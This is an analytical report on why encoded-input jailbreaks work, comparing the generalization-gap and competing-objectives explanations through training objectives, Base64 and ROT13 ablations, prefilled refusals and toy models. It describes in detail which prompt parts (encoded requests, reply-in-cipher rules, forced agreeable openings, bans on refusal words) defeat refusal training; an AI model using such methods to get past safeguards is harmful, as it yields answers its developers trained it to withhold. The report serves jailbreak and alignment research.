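# Competing objectives and game framing as explanations of encoded-input jailbreaks

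## Refusal training, encoded prompts and the two explanations

Developers of large language models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it learned to refuse. In one well-known kind, someone writes the request in a cipher or a computer encoding, and a model that refuses the plain English version answers the encoded one. Researchers disagree about why this works. One explanation is a generalization gap, meaning that the model can read the encoding but its refusal training never covered text of that sort. The other is competing objectives, meaning that the roles, rules and tasks that usually accompany an encoded request may bring the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. Both explanations start from the fact that developers train these models in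 stages, with very different amounts of text at each stage.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of text from the tokens before it. The developer adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which documents a family of openly published models, reports totals of 4 to 6.6 trillion tokens, with at least 90% of the computation going into a first stage of mostly web text. Pretraining produces a base model, which treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

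Instruction tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The developers first fine-tuned the model on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for prompts from a set of 33,000, and the developers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts made outputs with high predicted rankings more probable. Later recipes use more data. The one for Olmo 3, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) largely follows, has 2.1 million worked examples and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. At the pair stage, it trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

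Refusal training uses the same machinery, and developers often fold it into the same runs. In the simplest version, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, they mix harmful requests paired with refusals into the ordinary fine-tuning data and minimize the usual loss over the whole mixture:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target answer. The formula is the same whether the target is a soup recipe or a refusal. Nothing in it marks a request as harmful, so the model has to learn from the examples which prompts to refuse, and only testing can show how far that learning extends beyond them. On ordinary prompts, a small share of refusals can be effective. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, citing earlier work, reports that around 5% refusal pairs is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Some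 developers use a far smaller share. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 4,000 safety examples in its fine-tuning data, alongside roughly 790,000 for instruction following and 822,000 conversations involving tools.

Refusing too much is also a fault, and developers train against it. In its preference data, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) marks safe answers to harmful prompts as preferred and unsafe ones as rejected. For harmless prompts, it marks helpful answers as preferred and needless refusals as rejected. The same training encourages refusal on some prompts and discourages it on others, and the balance is hard to strike. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) finds that models almost never refuse before instruction tuning, and that afterwards they refuse reliably but also turn down more harmless requests.

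OpenAI has partly moved away from this scheme. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training treats each prompt as either safe or unsafe, and becomes brittle when the user's intent is unclear. Their alternative, used in GPT-5, scores the answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), each between 0 and 1. The reward is h × s, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A model trained this way may give a general, harmless answer where an older one would have refused, so refusals are a less complete record of its safety behavior.

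### Why a model can read an encoding

An encoding rewrites text by a fixed rule that anyone who knows the rule can reverse. Here is one harmless sentence in four forms:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | Many hands make light work. |
| Caesar cipher, shift of 3 | Pdqb kdqgv pdnh oljkw zrun. |
| ROT13 (shift of 13) | Znal unaqf znxr yvtug jbex. |
| Base64 | TWFueSBoYW5kcyBtYWtlIGxpZ2h0IHdvcmsu |

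A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Base64 is an encoding, not a cipher, designed to carry images and attachments through channels that accept only text. It splits every three bytes (three ordinary letters, 24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters, so "Man" becomes "TWFu". Homoglyph substitution swaps letters for near-identical ones from other alphabets, so the text looks almost the same to a person but the model receives different characters.

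Models learn to read some of these schemes without being deliberately taught. Base64 is common on the web, and the post *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that a model learns to read it because this helps predict the text of pages where it appears. Experiments on ciphers give good support to this kind of account. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode sentences at each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts, always naming the shift and giving a worked example. It got 82% right at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but 2% at a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common in web text because tutorials use 1 and 3, and forums use 13 to hide spoilers. On all the other shifts, GPT-4 scored below 3%. Difficulty cannot explain this pattern, since a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3.

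Morse code and Bacon's cipher show a similar contrast. Both stretch a text to about seven or eight times its usual number of tokens, but *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) finds that models are much better at Morse, which is common in pretraining text. Still, models don't seem limited to reading what they met in pretraining. In the same benchmark, o4-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, does far better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a less common cipher that reverses the alphabet. Models can also learn part of an unfamiliar substitution from examples in the prompt, an effect that *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) finds to be small but consistent across six models and four datasets.

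Models differ greatly in their ability to read encoded text. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families recovered 86, 87 and 87 of 87 Base64 messages, respectively. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that none of the four small open models they tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, could read Base64. Models can also produce decodings that are fluent but wrong. When the letters were shifted by 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

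A model that can read a request won't necessarily act on it, but instruction tuning seems to generalize beyond its training examples. The model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on mostly English prompts sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. *LLMs Understand Base64* compares this to Base64, suggesting that a model may answer an encoded question as it answers one in French, without translating it first. The generalization gap concerns whether refusal generalizes as far as instruction following does.

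### What an encoded prompt contains

An encoded prompt is a prompt whose request is in a cipher, character encoding or other transformed text that the model must read back. It may contain up to five parts:

- the transformed request itself;
- a format rule, which is an instruction about the form of the reply, such as answering only in the cipher;
- a role, for example that of an expert in the cipher;
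- an explanation of how the cipher works;
- demonstrations, meaning example exchanges for the model to imitate.

Everything in the prompt apart from the request and its encoding counts as framing. An explanation or a demonstration can help a model decode a cipher it would otherwise misread, so removing it could lower the number of harmful answers just because the model can no longer decode the request. A demonstration may also give the model a pattern of compliance to continue, in which case removing it would affect both decoding and refusal.

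Most experiments compare a plain request with a complete encoded prompt and so change several parts at once. Zhang and colleagues criticize the standard test for this, since both the template and the characters differ from the plain version. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) acknowledges the same problem. The Base64 prompts also contain emojis and an instruction to decode and comply, so Maddula does not attribute the result to any single change. The prompt in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) that made Base64 the standard example of a generalization gap also included a format rule asking for the reply in Base64. The difference in refusals between such prompts and plain English is real, but it could come from the encoding, the framing or the two combined.

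### Counting refusals, answers and misreadings

The main measures in this literature are the refusal rate and the attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful, on-topic answer, as scored by a person or another model. The two rates nearly add up to 100% on plain English prompts. Estimating one from the other can be badly wrong on encoded prompts, because a model may neither refuse nor give a harmful, on-topic answer. Wei and colleagues already used a third category, "unclear", for replies that were off topic or showed no understanding of the prompt.

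Maddula's figures show how large that category can get. Five small open models answered 300 harmful requests each, first in plain text and then in Base64 prompts. With Base64, harmful answers fell from 22.87% to 0.13%, but safe responses also fell, from 76.87% to 32.93%, and failures to understand rose from almost nothing to 65.60%. Mistral 7B, for example, wrote that it had decoded a request about attacking a database and then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. An evaluator who counted every reply without harmful content as safe would report 99.9% safety on these prompts, while one who counted everything outside the safe responses as a successful attack would report a 67% success rate for the attack. Both would misclassify the failures to understand. Maddula's percentage for misunderstanding may be somewhat high, since the automated judge chose that label more often than a human annotator did,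 but not by enough to make a two-way count accurate.

A model can refuse a request because it cannot read it. Zhang and colleagues gave another version of Mistral 7B requests in Unicode's mathematical bold letters, which it could not decode at all, and it refused every request, harmful or harmless. Its perfect refusal rate on the harmful requests therefore does not show whether it recognizes harm.

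Careful studies test separately whether a model can read the encoded text. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) gives the model the encoded text and instructs it to write out only the decoded version. A program then compares the output with the original, allowing small errors but requiring most of the content words to match. Otherwise, a decoding that got the standard opening right but lost the actual request could pass. The test measures whether a model can decode when told to, not whether it does so when the prompt asks for something else.

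Judges bring errors of their own. Models often just repeat the encoded text or restate the request, and *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) warns that a judge may score such an echo of a harmful request as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues met the opposite error, with their judge scoring echoes as refusals. Graded scoring helps with a different weakness, namely that a bare yes or no gives a useless answer the same credit as a detailed one. The StrongREJECT rubric, as *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) applies it, computes

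H = (1 − f)(c + s − 2) / 8

where f is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a vague and unconvincing attempt at an answer. A fully convincing and specific one scores 1.

### The dispute in brief

Wei and colleagues gave both explanations their usual form in 2023. The generalization-gap explanation, which they called mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model can therefore understand and follow a request in Base64 even though it never learned to refuse one in that encoding. The competing-objectives explanation is that refusal training does apply to the request, but the prompt also calls for behavior that instruction tuning and pretraining favor, such as keeping to a format or continuing a reply that has begun agreeably.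 The model answers when those pressures outweigh the pressure to refuse. The two explanations are compatible, since an unfamiliar encoding may weaken the tendency to refuse and a format rule may then overcome what remains. The disagreement is over how much each contributes to a given jailbreak.

Surveys and introductions have mostly answered that question by classifying the attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) follows Wei and colleagues in classifying Base64 requests under mismatched generalization, and prompts that steer the opening of the reply under competing objectives. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, add a class of mixed attacks and concede that the reasons safeguards fail remain "insufficiently understood". The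 classification of Base64 may also be going out of date. Handa, Zhang and colleagues, in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, think it likely that newer models' safety training already includes common ciphers such as Base64. If they are right, a complete absence of such text from refusal training can't explain why a Base64 prompt still works on a newer model, and the prompt's framing is an obvious alternative to investigate.

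## What each explanation says and predicts

According to Wei and colleagues, competing objectives arise because developers train one network to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A prompt can then force the model to choose between the forbidden answer and a reply that pretraining and instruction tuning heavily penalize. In a generalization gap, by contrast, refusal doesn't carry over to the prompt, and the model responds "without safety considerations".

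Peláez-González and colleagues restate the two failures as regions of training data. They place competing objectives in the region where helpful and harmful responses overlap, and the generalization gap in the part of the pretraining text that preference data don't cover. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions where the data include some harmful material but too little. Coverage is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer who adds a hundred Base64 refusals to the training set may still not have covered Base64 adequately.

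### Is the conflict built into training?

Wei and colleagues argue that jailbreaks may be inherent to current safety training and that larger models alone won't solve the problem. For competing objectives, they point to the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximized in the reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT, the instruction-following models they built from GPT-3. In slightly simplified notation:

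objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the model in training, x a prompt, y the model's reply, and E an average. The reward model produces the score r(x, y). The β term penalizes drift from the starting model, π_SFT, and grows as the model in training favors replies to which π_SFT gives low probability. Averaged over replies, it is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The γ term rewards the model for still assigning high probability to z, passages of ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse on some public language benchmarks. They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

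Wei and colleagues argue that the β and γ terms pull the model back toward its earlier behavior, so even during safety training the developer trades safety against pretraining, and a prompt can exploit that trade-off. A larger model with the same objective has the same trade-off. They also note that the same principles of attack worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, and suggest that a full solution may require bringing human values into pretraining itself.

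The formula supports a weaker claim than this. The penalty measures drift from a model that had already learned from human demonstrations, so staying close to that model is not the same as staying close to raw web text. InstructGPT also had no refusal training for the penalty to counteract. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness above harmlessness when labeling training data, and they allowed the model to comply with harmful requests. Raising γ, the weight on the pretraining term, lowered the reward model's scores but barely changed human ratings. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

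The strength of the drift penalty can be estimated. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that when the objective contains only the reward and the KL penalty, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For one particular refusal and one particular harmful answer to the same prompt, Z cancels and the logarithm of the odds is a sum:

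log-odds of the refusal = log-odds under π₀ + (reward for refusal − reward for answer) / β

The objectives compete in this sum, since a prompt that makes refusal improbable under the starting model lowers it. But dividing by a β of 0.02 multiplies the reward gap by 50. In Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, a gap of 0.2 means that a labeler would prefer the refusal about 55% of the time. Even that slight preference would multiply the odds of refusing by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a fully optimized model of this kind answered a harmful request, the more likely cause would be the reward model, which must have scored the answer about as high as the refusal or higher.

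Real models are not fully optimized. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum for training on human preferences and on automatically checkable answers, but notes that many practical algorithms only approximate the objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. Removing the β term would therefore not remove the influence of pretraining, because a short period of fine-tuning leaves the network close to where it started.

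Wei and colleagues are right that model size alone does not guarantee refusal, but "inherent" is too strong, because a developer can change how the reward weighs helpfulness against safety. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 by multiplying the two scores.

Wei and colleagues' argument about scale is more convincing for the generalization gap. A larger model acquires more abilities, and refusal training may have to cover each new one. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in Base64, while GPT-4 could, with fewer safeguards than in plain English. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a Base64 request. This argument, too, applies only to scaling by itself, because developers can extend refusal training as abilities grow.

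### How a format rule can defeat refusal

Suppose a prompt combines a harmful request with a rule that the reply must open with an agreeable phrase. According to Wei and colleagues, the model follows the rule because it looks harmless and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then unlikely to come next, because pretraining text seldom contains a cheerful acceptance followed by a refusal. A rule that bans the words that usually begin a refusal can also work, because the words the model uses instead are more likely to begin an answer.

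The content of the rule matters. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 lost most of its tendency to comply. When they replaced the ban on the usual refusal language with rules encouraging it, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers.

An encoded prompt typically asks the model to reply in the cipher. That instruction also looks harmless, but it is less obvious why following it would make refusal less likely, since a reply in cipher need not open with agreement. Perhaps the model learned its refusals largely as stock English phrases and rarely produces them in code. Wei and colleagues found that encoded input mattered more than encoded output in their Base64 prompt, but that the two together were by far the most potent. They inferred that the part of the reply already written affects whether the model refuses, as it does when a reply opens with agreement.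 Their standard example of a generalization gap thus seems to involve a mechanism they describe under competing objectives.

Later work helps explain why the opening of a reply has so much influence. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to base models, which have had no refusal training, and in some runs supplied the first words of the reply. With no words supplied, 68.6% of the replies from base Llama-2-7B were harmful. The figure fell to 16.4% when the reply began with "I cannot" and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model can already continue a refusal, so refusal training can achieve a lot just by teaching it to start one.

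The safety-trained version of the model seems to rely on this shortcut. It began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues also compared the trained and base models' predictions on harmful answers token by token, and found that they differed mainly over the first few tokens. The trained model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

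Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. People don't naturally write examples in which someone begins a harmful answer and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for the missing examples, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely generates a harmful beginning, so it receives almost no penalty for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. A training example changes the network through its gradient, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment. As the model's probability for the correct next token approaches 1, that token's contribution to the gradient approaches 0. The rest of a refusal is already fairly predictable from its opening, so the model learns mostly from the opening. Their proof assumes that the model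 is nearly certain of the later tokens. In two Llama base models, the probabilities they measured rose sharply after the opening but stayed well below 1, so they claim support only for a weaker version of the assumption.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow refusal as a known property of current models, but it depends on how the developer trains them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that presenting the training material in stages suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of the reply. This is another reason to doubt that the general form of the objective determines the weakness.

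Qi and colleagues put the opening tokens directly into the reply. With a format rule, the model has to write those tokens itself, and it may refuse immediately instead. The experiment is good evidence that an opening can lead a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse, but it does not show that a model will follow the format rule in the first place.

### One refusal rate, several possible causes

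A toy model, original to this report, shows why a refusal rate cannot by itself identify the cause of a jailbreak. The coefficients are invented and fit no data:

P(refuse) = sigmoid(6h − 4g)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns any number u into a probability. It gives 0.5 when u is 0 and approaches 1 as u grows. The harm the model detects in the request is h, and the pressure to comply is g. The two are added inside the sigmoid, much as the starting odds and the reward gap are in Korbak and colleagues' result.

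| Prompt | h | g | 6h − 4g | P(refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Harm poorly recognized | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Strong pressure to comply | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Harm somewhat less recognized | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Somewhat more pressure | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Both mild changes together | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

A loss of recognition and a rise in pressure can each lower refusal from 0.98 to 0.31, and an evaluator who sees only the 0.31 can't tell which occurred. Refusal could also fall to 0.31 if the model recognized the harm fully (h = 1) but gave it less weight, with the coefficient dropping from 6 to 1.2. That would also be a generalization gap, because recognition of harm would carry over to the new input but the learned response to it would not.

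Together, the mild changes lower refusal to 31%, though each alone lowers it by only about 15 percentage points. Adding the separate losses would leave refusal near 68%. The combined drop is larger because the sigmoid is flat near 1 and steep in the middle.

The success of a combination of jailbreak techniques is weak evidence for any particular cause. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together by moving the prompt outside what safety training covers, and it presents its compound attacks as validation of mismatched generalization. However, the same pattern appears in the toy model whether both changes lower recognition, both add pressure, or one does each.

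### Where the predictions differ

Researchers can distinguish the explanations by varying the framing and the encoding separately, measuring what happens inside the model, and comparing different models and different remedies. The table lists each explanation's predictions, assuming it accounts for most of the effect.

| Test | Generalization gap | Competing objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Framing around a plain-text request | Refusals stay about as common as without the framing | Refusals fall |
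| Encoded request with minimal framing | Refusals fall, provided the model can read the request | Refusals stay common |
| Harm recognition inside the model | Weak, or present without its usual effect on refusal | Strong, but outweighed |
| Stronger models | Failures appear as models learn to read new encodings, and shrink as refusal training covers them | The same framings keep working across encodings, including familiar ones |
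| Most effective remedy | Refusal training on encoded requests, or decoding the request before a safety check | Training to put refusal ahead of format rules and to stop after a compliant opening |

The scaffold condition is a control that keeps the framing but not the encoding, by putting plain text in the template of an encoded prompt. If refusals fall in this condition, the framing can cause the failure, although it may not account for all of it in the encoded version. If refusals don't fall, the framing may still matter when the text is encoded, because some framing, such as the role of a cipher expert, makes little sense without text to decipher.

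The opposite test, encoding without framing, cannot fully exclude framing. A bare Base64 string leaves it unclear whether the model should answer, translate or identify it, so a model that decodes the string and stops has neither refused nor complied. Researchers need to add a short instruction to answer, which is itself a little framing, and to test separately whether the model can read the encoding.

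Measurements of harm recognition depend on when and where researchers take them. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports that harmful and safe requests initially produce distinct activations in a model, but that the difference largely disappears after a compliant opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the signal persists, and even strengthens as the reply grows, if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. A weak signal in the middle of a reply could therefore result from compliance or from reading the activations at the wrong position. Researchers can get the cleanest measurement for this dispute just before the first token of the reply.

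Results from stronger models are the hardest to interpret. These models may read more encodings and follow format rules more faithfully, which would make some jailbreaks easier, but they may also recognize harm better. Total attack success mixes these effects, so it is more useful to look at which requests the model answers and which it refuses. If a model has just learned to read a cipher and answers harmful requests in it with hardly any framing, that fits the generalization gap. Competing objectives fits a model that refuses bare requests in many ciphers but complies in all of them when the prompt adds the same format rule.

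Developers can test the explanations more directly by changing the training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama model on recovery examples, in which a harmful answer begins but a refusal follows. Harmful continuations after five supplied tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. One could repeat this training without encoded examples, then test the model on encoded prompts. A large improvement would favor competing objectives, since the training would have taught the model nothing about the encoding. One could also train refusals only on bare encoded requests, then restore the framing. If the model kept refusing, the gap in its earlier refusal training would look like the main problem. A partial improvement in either experiment would be harder to interpret. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, told Princeton Engineering that deeper alignment is necessary for robust defenses but not sufficient.

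### Does competition reduce to a generalization gap?

These predictions assume that familiarity and pressure are separate, which a skeptic could deny. If refusal-training data contain few requests wrapped in expert roles, odd formats and games, then a model that answers such a request has failed to generalize to unfamiliar framing, much as it might fail to generalize to Base64. Competing objectives would then be a kind of generalization failure.

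Some published work supports the skeptic. Wei and colleagues classify a demand for short words as competing objectives, but a request for an unusual output format such as JSON as mismatched generalization. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes to both causes the success of a single dialogue format, because the format relies on the model's training to follow instructions across turns and safety data rarely include such dialogues. Targeted training also seems able to fix a weakness attributed to competing objectives. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed.

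Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) also provide experimental support in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They created both failures separately in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with some material, and certain combinations counted as unsafe. The researchers imitated competing objectives with inputs that called for a safe task and an unsafe one at once. They imitated a generalization gap by using a new symbol for an operation that safety training had covered only under its familiar symbol. Successful jailbreaks of both kinds produced activations close to those of safe inputs and were largely unaffected by the changes that safety training had made to the network's weights.

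If that result holds for large models, harm recognition may weaken when objectives compete, and the internal test becomes much less useful for distinguishing the explanations. But I would not rely heavily on that result.

 

The competing-objectives inputs mixed safe and unsafe content, and that mixture alone could move the activations toward the safe group. An encoded prompt with a format rule differs because the rule adds no safe subject matter to the request.

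The best reply to the skeptic is that unfamiliarity does not predict which framings work. Wei and colleagues' reversed rules were about as long and as odd as the originals, and there is no reason to think that refusal training had covered them better. Yet the original rules produced harmful answers and the reversed ones produced none. The obvious difference is whether the rules push the reply toward or away from refusal, which a theory based only on distance from the training data leaves out. The comparison isn't perfect, because the reversed rules actively encourage refusal and could offset some of the effect of unfamiliarity. Equally odd rules that push in neither direction would be a better control.

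The skeptic is still right that enough coverage might overcome the pressure. In the toy model, further training could raise the weight on h until no ordinary value of g outweighed it. But poor recognition of harm leads to an answer only because something pushes the model to give one. With h at 0.2 and g at 0, the toy model would still refuse 77% of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep both variables and ask how much an encoding or a format rule changes each one.

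Keeping the explanations separate also helps in judging a remedy. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request under the role-play framings it resisted. We would expect this if training had taught the model to reject the framing itself, whether or not the request was harmful.

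## Comparing encodings, format rules and role-play across models

In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues tried encodings, format rules and role-play on the same harmful requests, so their experiment is an early, partial test of these predictions. The models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They still matter because most later work takes its examples, and often its explanations, from this experiment.

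The researchers tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 30 include a plain-request control and several ablations, which are versions of a method with one part removed or altered. The researchers tried each method on a curated set of 32 requests. Half were the harmful examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the rest were adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers. Developers had used examples like these to guide safety training, so getting the models to answer them should have been hard.

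The researchers also checked their results on a larger set of 317 requests. GPT-4 wrote 500 candidates, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and anything that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data, so they could not have tailored their methods to it. However, they ran only the three most successful methods on it, so all the results below about the parts of the Base64 prompt come from 32 requests.

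Wei and colleagues labeled more than 5,000 replies by hand because many were encoded or garbled, but they did not score the quality of the harmful answers. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) later tested 37 methods on 313 requests, using their own graded rubric to score answer quality. Scores were usually well below those first reported, and unusual encodings often seemed to make the answers worse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) likewise finds that many methods classified under the generalization gap produce poorer answers than their refusal rates suggest. The 2023 success rates therefore probably overstate how useful the answers were. This matters less here because the dispute is about why models fail to refuse.

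### The parts of the Base64 prompt

The ablations of the Base64 prompt separate the encoded request from the rule to reply in Base64. Each cell gives the shares of the 32 requests that the model answered harmfully, refused, or answered unclearly.

| Request | Instruction | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 0.03 / 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.97 / 0.00 |
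| Plain | Reply in Base64 | 0.06 / 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.09 / 0.91 |
| Base64 | None | 0.16 / 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Base64 | Respond to the request | 0.09 / 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Base64 | Respond in Base64 | 0.34 / 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.56 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.06 / 0.91 |

Encoding alone did not stop GPT-4 or Claude from refusing most requests. When the prompt simply told them to respond to the encoded request, GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 and Claude refused 31. Both answered a harmless control question in Base64, so they could read at least some Base64 and did not refuse everything written in it. Refusal training seems to have generalized to Base64 requests much better than the usual account of this jailbreak implies. If a generalization gap were the main cause of the jailbreak, refusals should have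 fallen sharply in this condition.

The rule to reply in Base64 also did little by itself, producing two harmful answers from GPT-4 and one from Claude. With both parts in place, the counts rose to 11 and 12, more than the two small effects added together. The partial versions succeeded on at most five different requests for GPT-4 (three plus two) and one for Claude. So at least six requests on GPT-4 and 11 on Claude got a harmful answer from the full version but from neither partial one.

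The counts barely support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the encoded request matters more than the encoded reply. On GPT-4, the count is three for the request and two for the reply, while on Claude it is zero for the request and one for the reply. When the researchers fixed a typo and reran the Base64 conditions on the GPT models, the counts changed by up to one. The evidence for an interaction between the request and the reply is much stronger.

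This result also fits their classification least well. The reply rule does not make the request any less familiar, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the rise from three harmful answers to 11. They therefore compare the encoded reply to an agreeable opening, since a model that has begun in Base64 is unlikely to switch to an English refusal.

The rise may also have another cause. In one of the published transcripts, GPT-4 decodes the request, writes it out in English and then refuses it. Writing it in English puts the request in the form that refusal training covered best. A rule to reply in Base64 discourages this step and keeps the whole exchange in unfamiliar text. If this contributed to the rise, the format rule worked partly by preserving a generalization gap, and the two explanations overlap. The 2023 data are not enough to determine whether this happened. One could test it by pairing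 an encoded request with an equally strict format rule that leaves the reply in plain English. If harmful answers rose just as much, pressure to keep to a format would be the better explanation.

GPT-4 and Claude each refused 30 of the 32 requests written in plain English, even though they were told to reply in Base64. This counts against the simpler idea that models cannot refuse when they have to reply in encoded text, whether the two models refused in Base64 or broke the rule.

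In leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, GPT-4 refused 84% of requests and Claude refused all of them, so refusal carried over well to light respelling. It seemed to carry over less well to ROT13, where GPT-4 refused seven of 32 requests, answered five harmfully and gave unclear replies to the other 20. In one of the unclear replies, GPT-4 misread a question about unlicensed guns and recommended websites for fonts. Five harmful answers against seven refusals are too few to show much, and the ROT13 prompt had its own format rules, which could also have affected the replies.

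### What 32 requests can show

Souly and colleagues give a simple formula for the precision of a success rate. In the worst case, where the true rate is one half, the margin of error at 90% confidence is

margin = 1.64 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of requests. For their 313 requests the margin is 0.046. For 32 requests it is about 0.145, or between four and five requests either way.

The main Base64 result still holds. An exact test that treats the conditions as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.03 for GPT-4 (11 harmful answers against three) and about 0.0001 for Claude (12 against none). A paired test would be better because the requests were the same, but it needs the result for each request. Smaller differences are not good evidence of an effect. For example, GPT-4 gave five harmful answers to bare Base64 text and three when the prompt added an instruction to respond,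 which is no reason to think that the instruction made it safer.

The same limits apply to the combined methods, which were the most successful in the experiment. The simplest joined the full Base64 prompt to two format rules, one requiring an agreeable opening and one banning the usual language of refusal. It succeeded on 0.56 of requests on GPT-4 and 0.66 on Claude. A natural benchmark is how often at least one of the three parts would succeed if each worked independently of the others:

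GPT-4: 1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.61

Claude: 1 − (1 − 0.00)(1 − 0.16)(1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.48

The numbers subtracted from 1 inside the brackets are the success rates of the agreeable opening, the ban and Base64. On GPT-4 the combination fell below the benchmark by less than two requests. On Claude it exceeded the benchmark by 0.18, only about one and a half standard errors when sampling error in both figures is included.

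On Claude, the three parts succeeded separately on none, five and 12 requests, so they can account for at most 17 of the combination's 21 successes. At least four requests therefore needed more than one part at once. The counts don't support the same conclusion for GPT-4, where the parts succeeded on seven, eight and 11 requests and could together have covered all 18 of the combination's successes.

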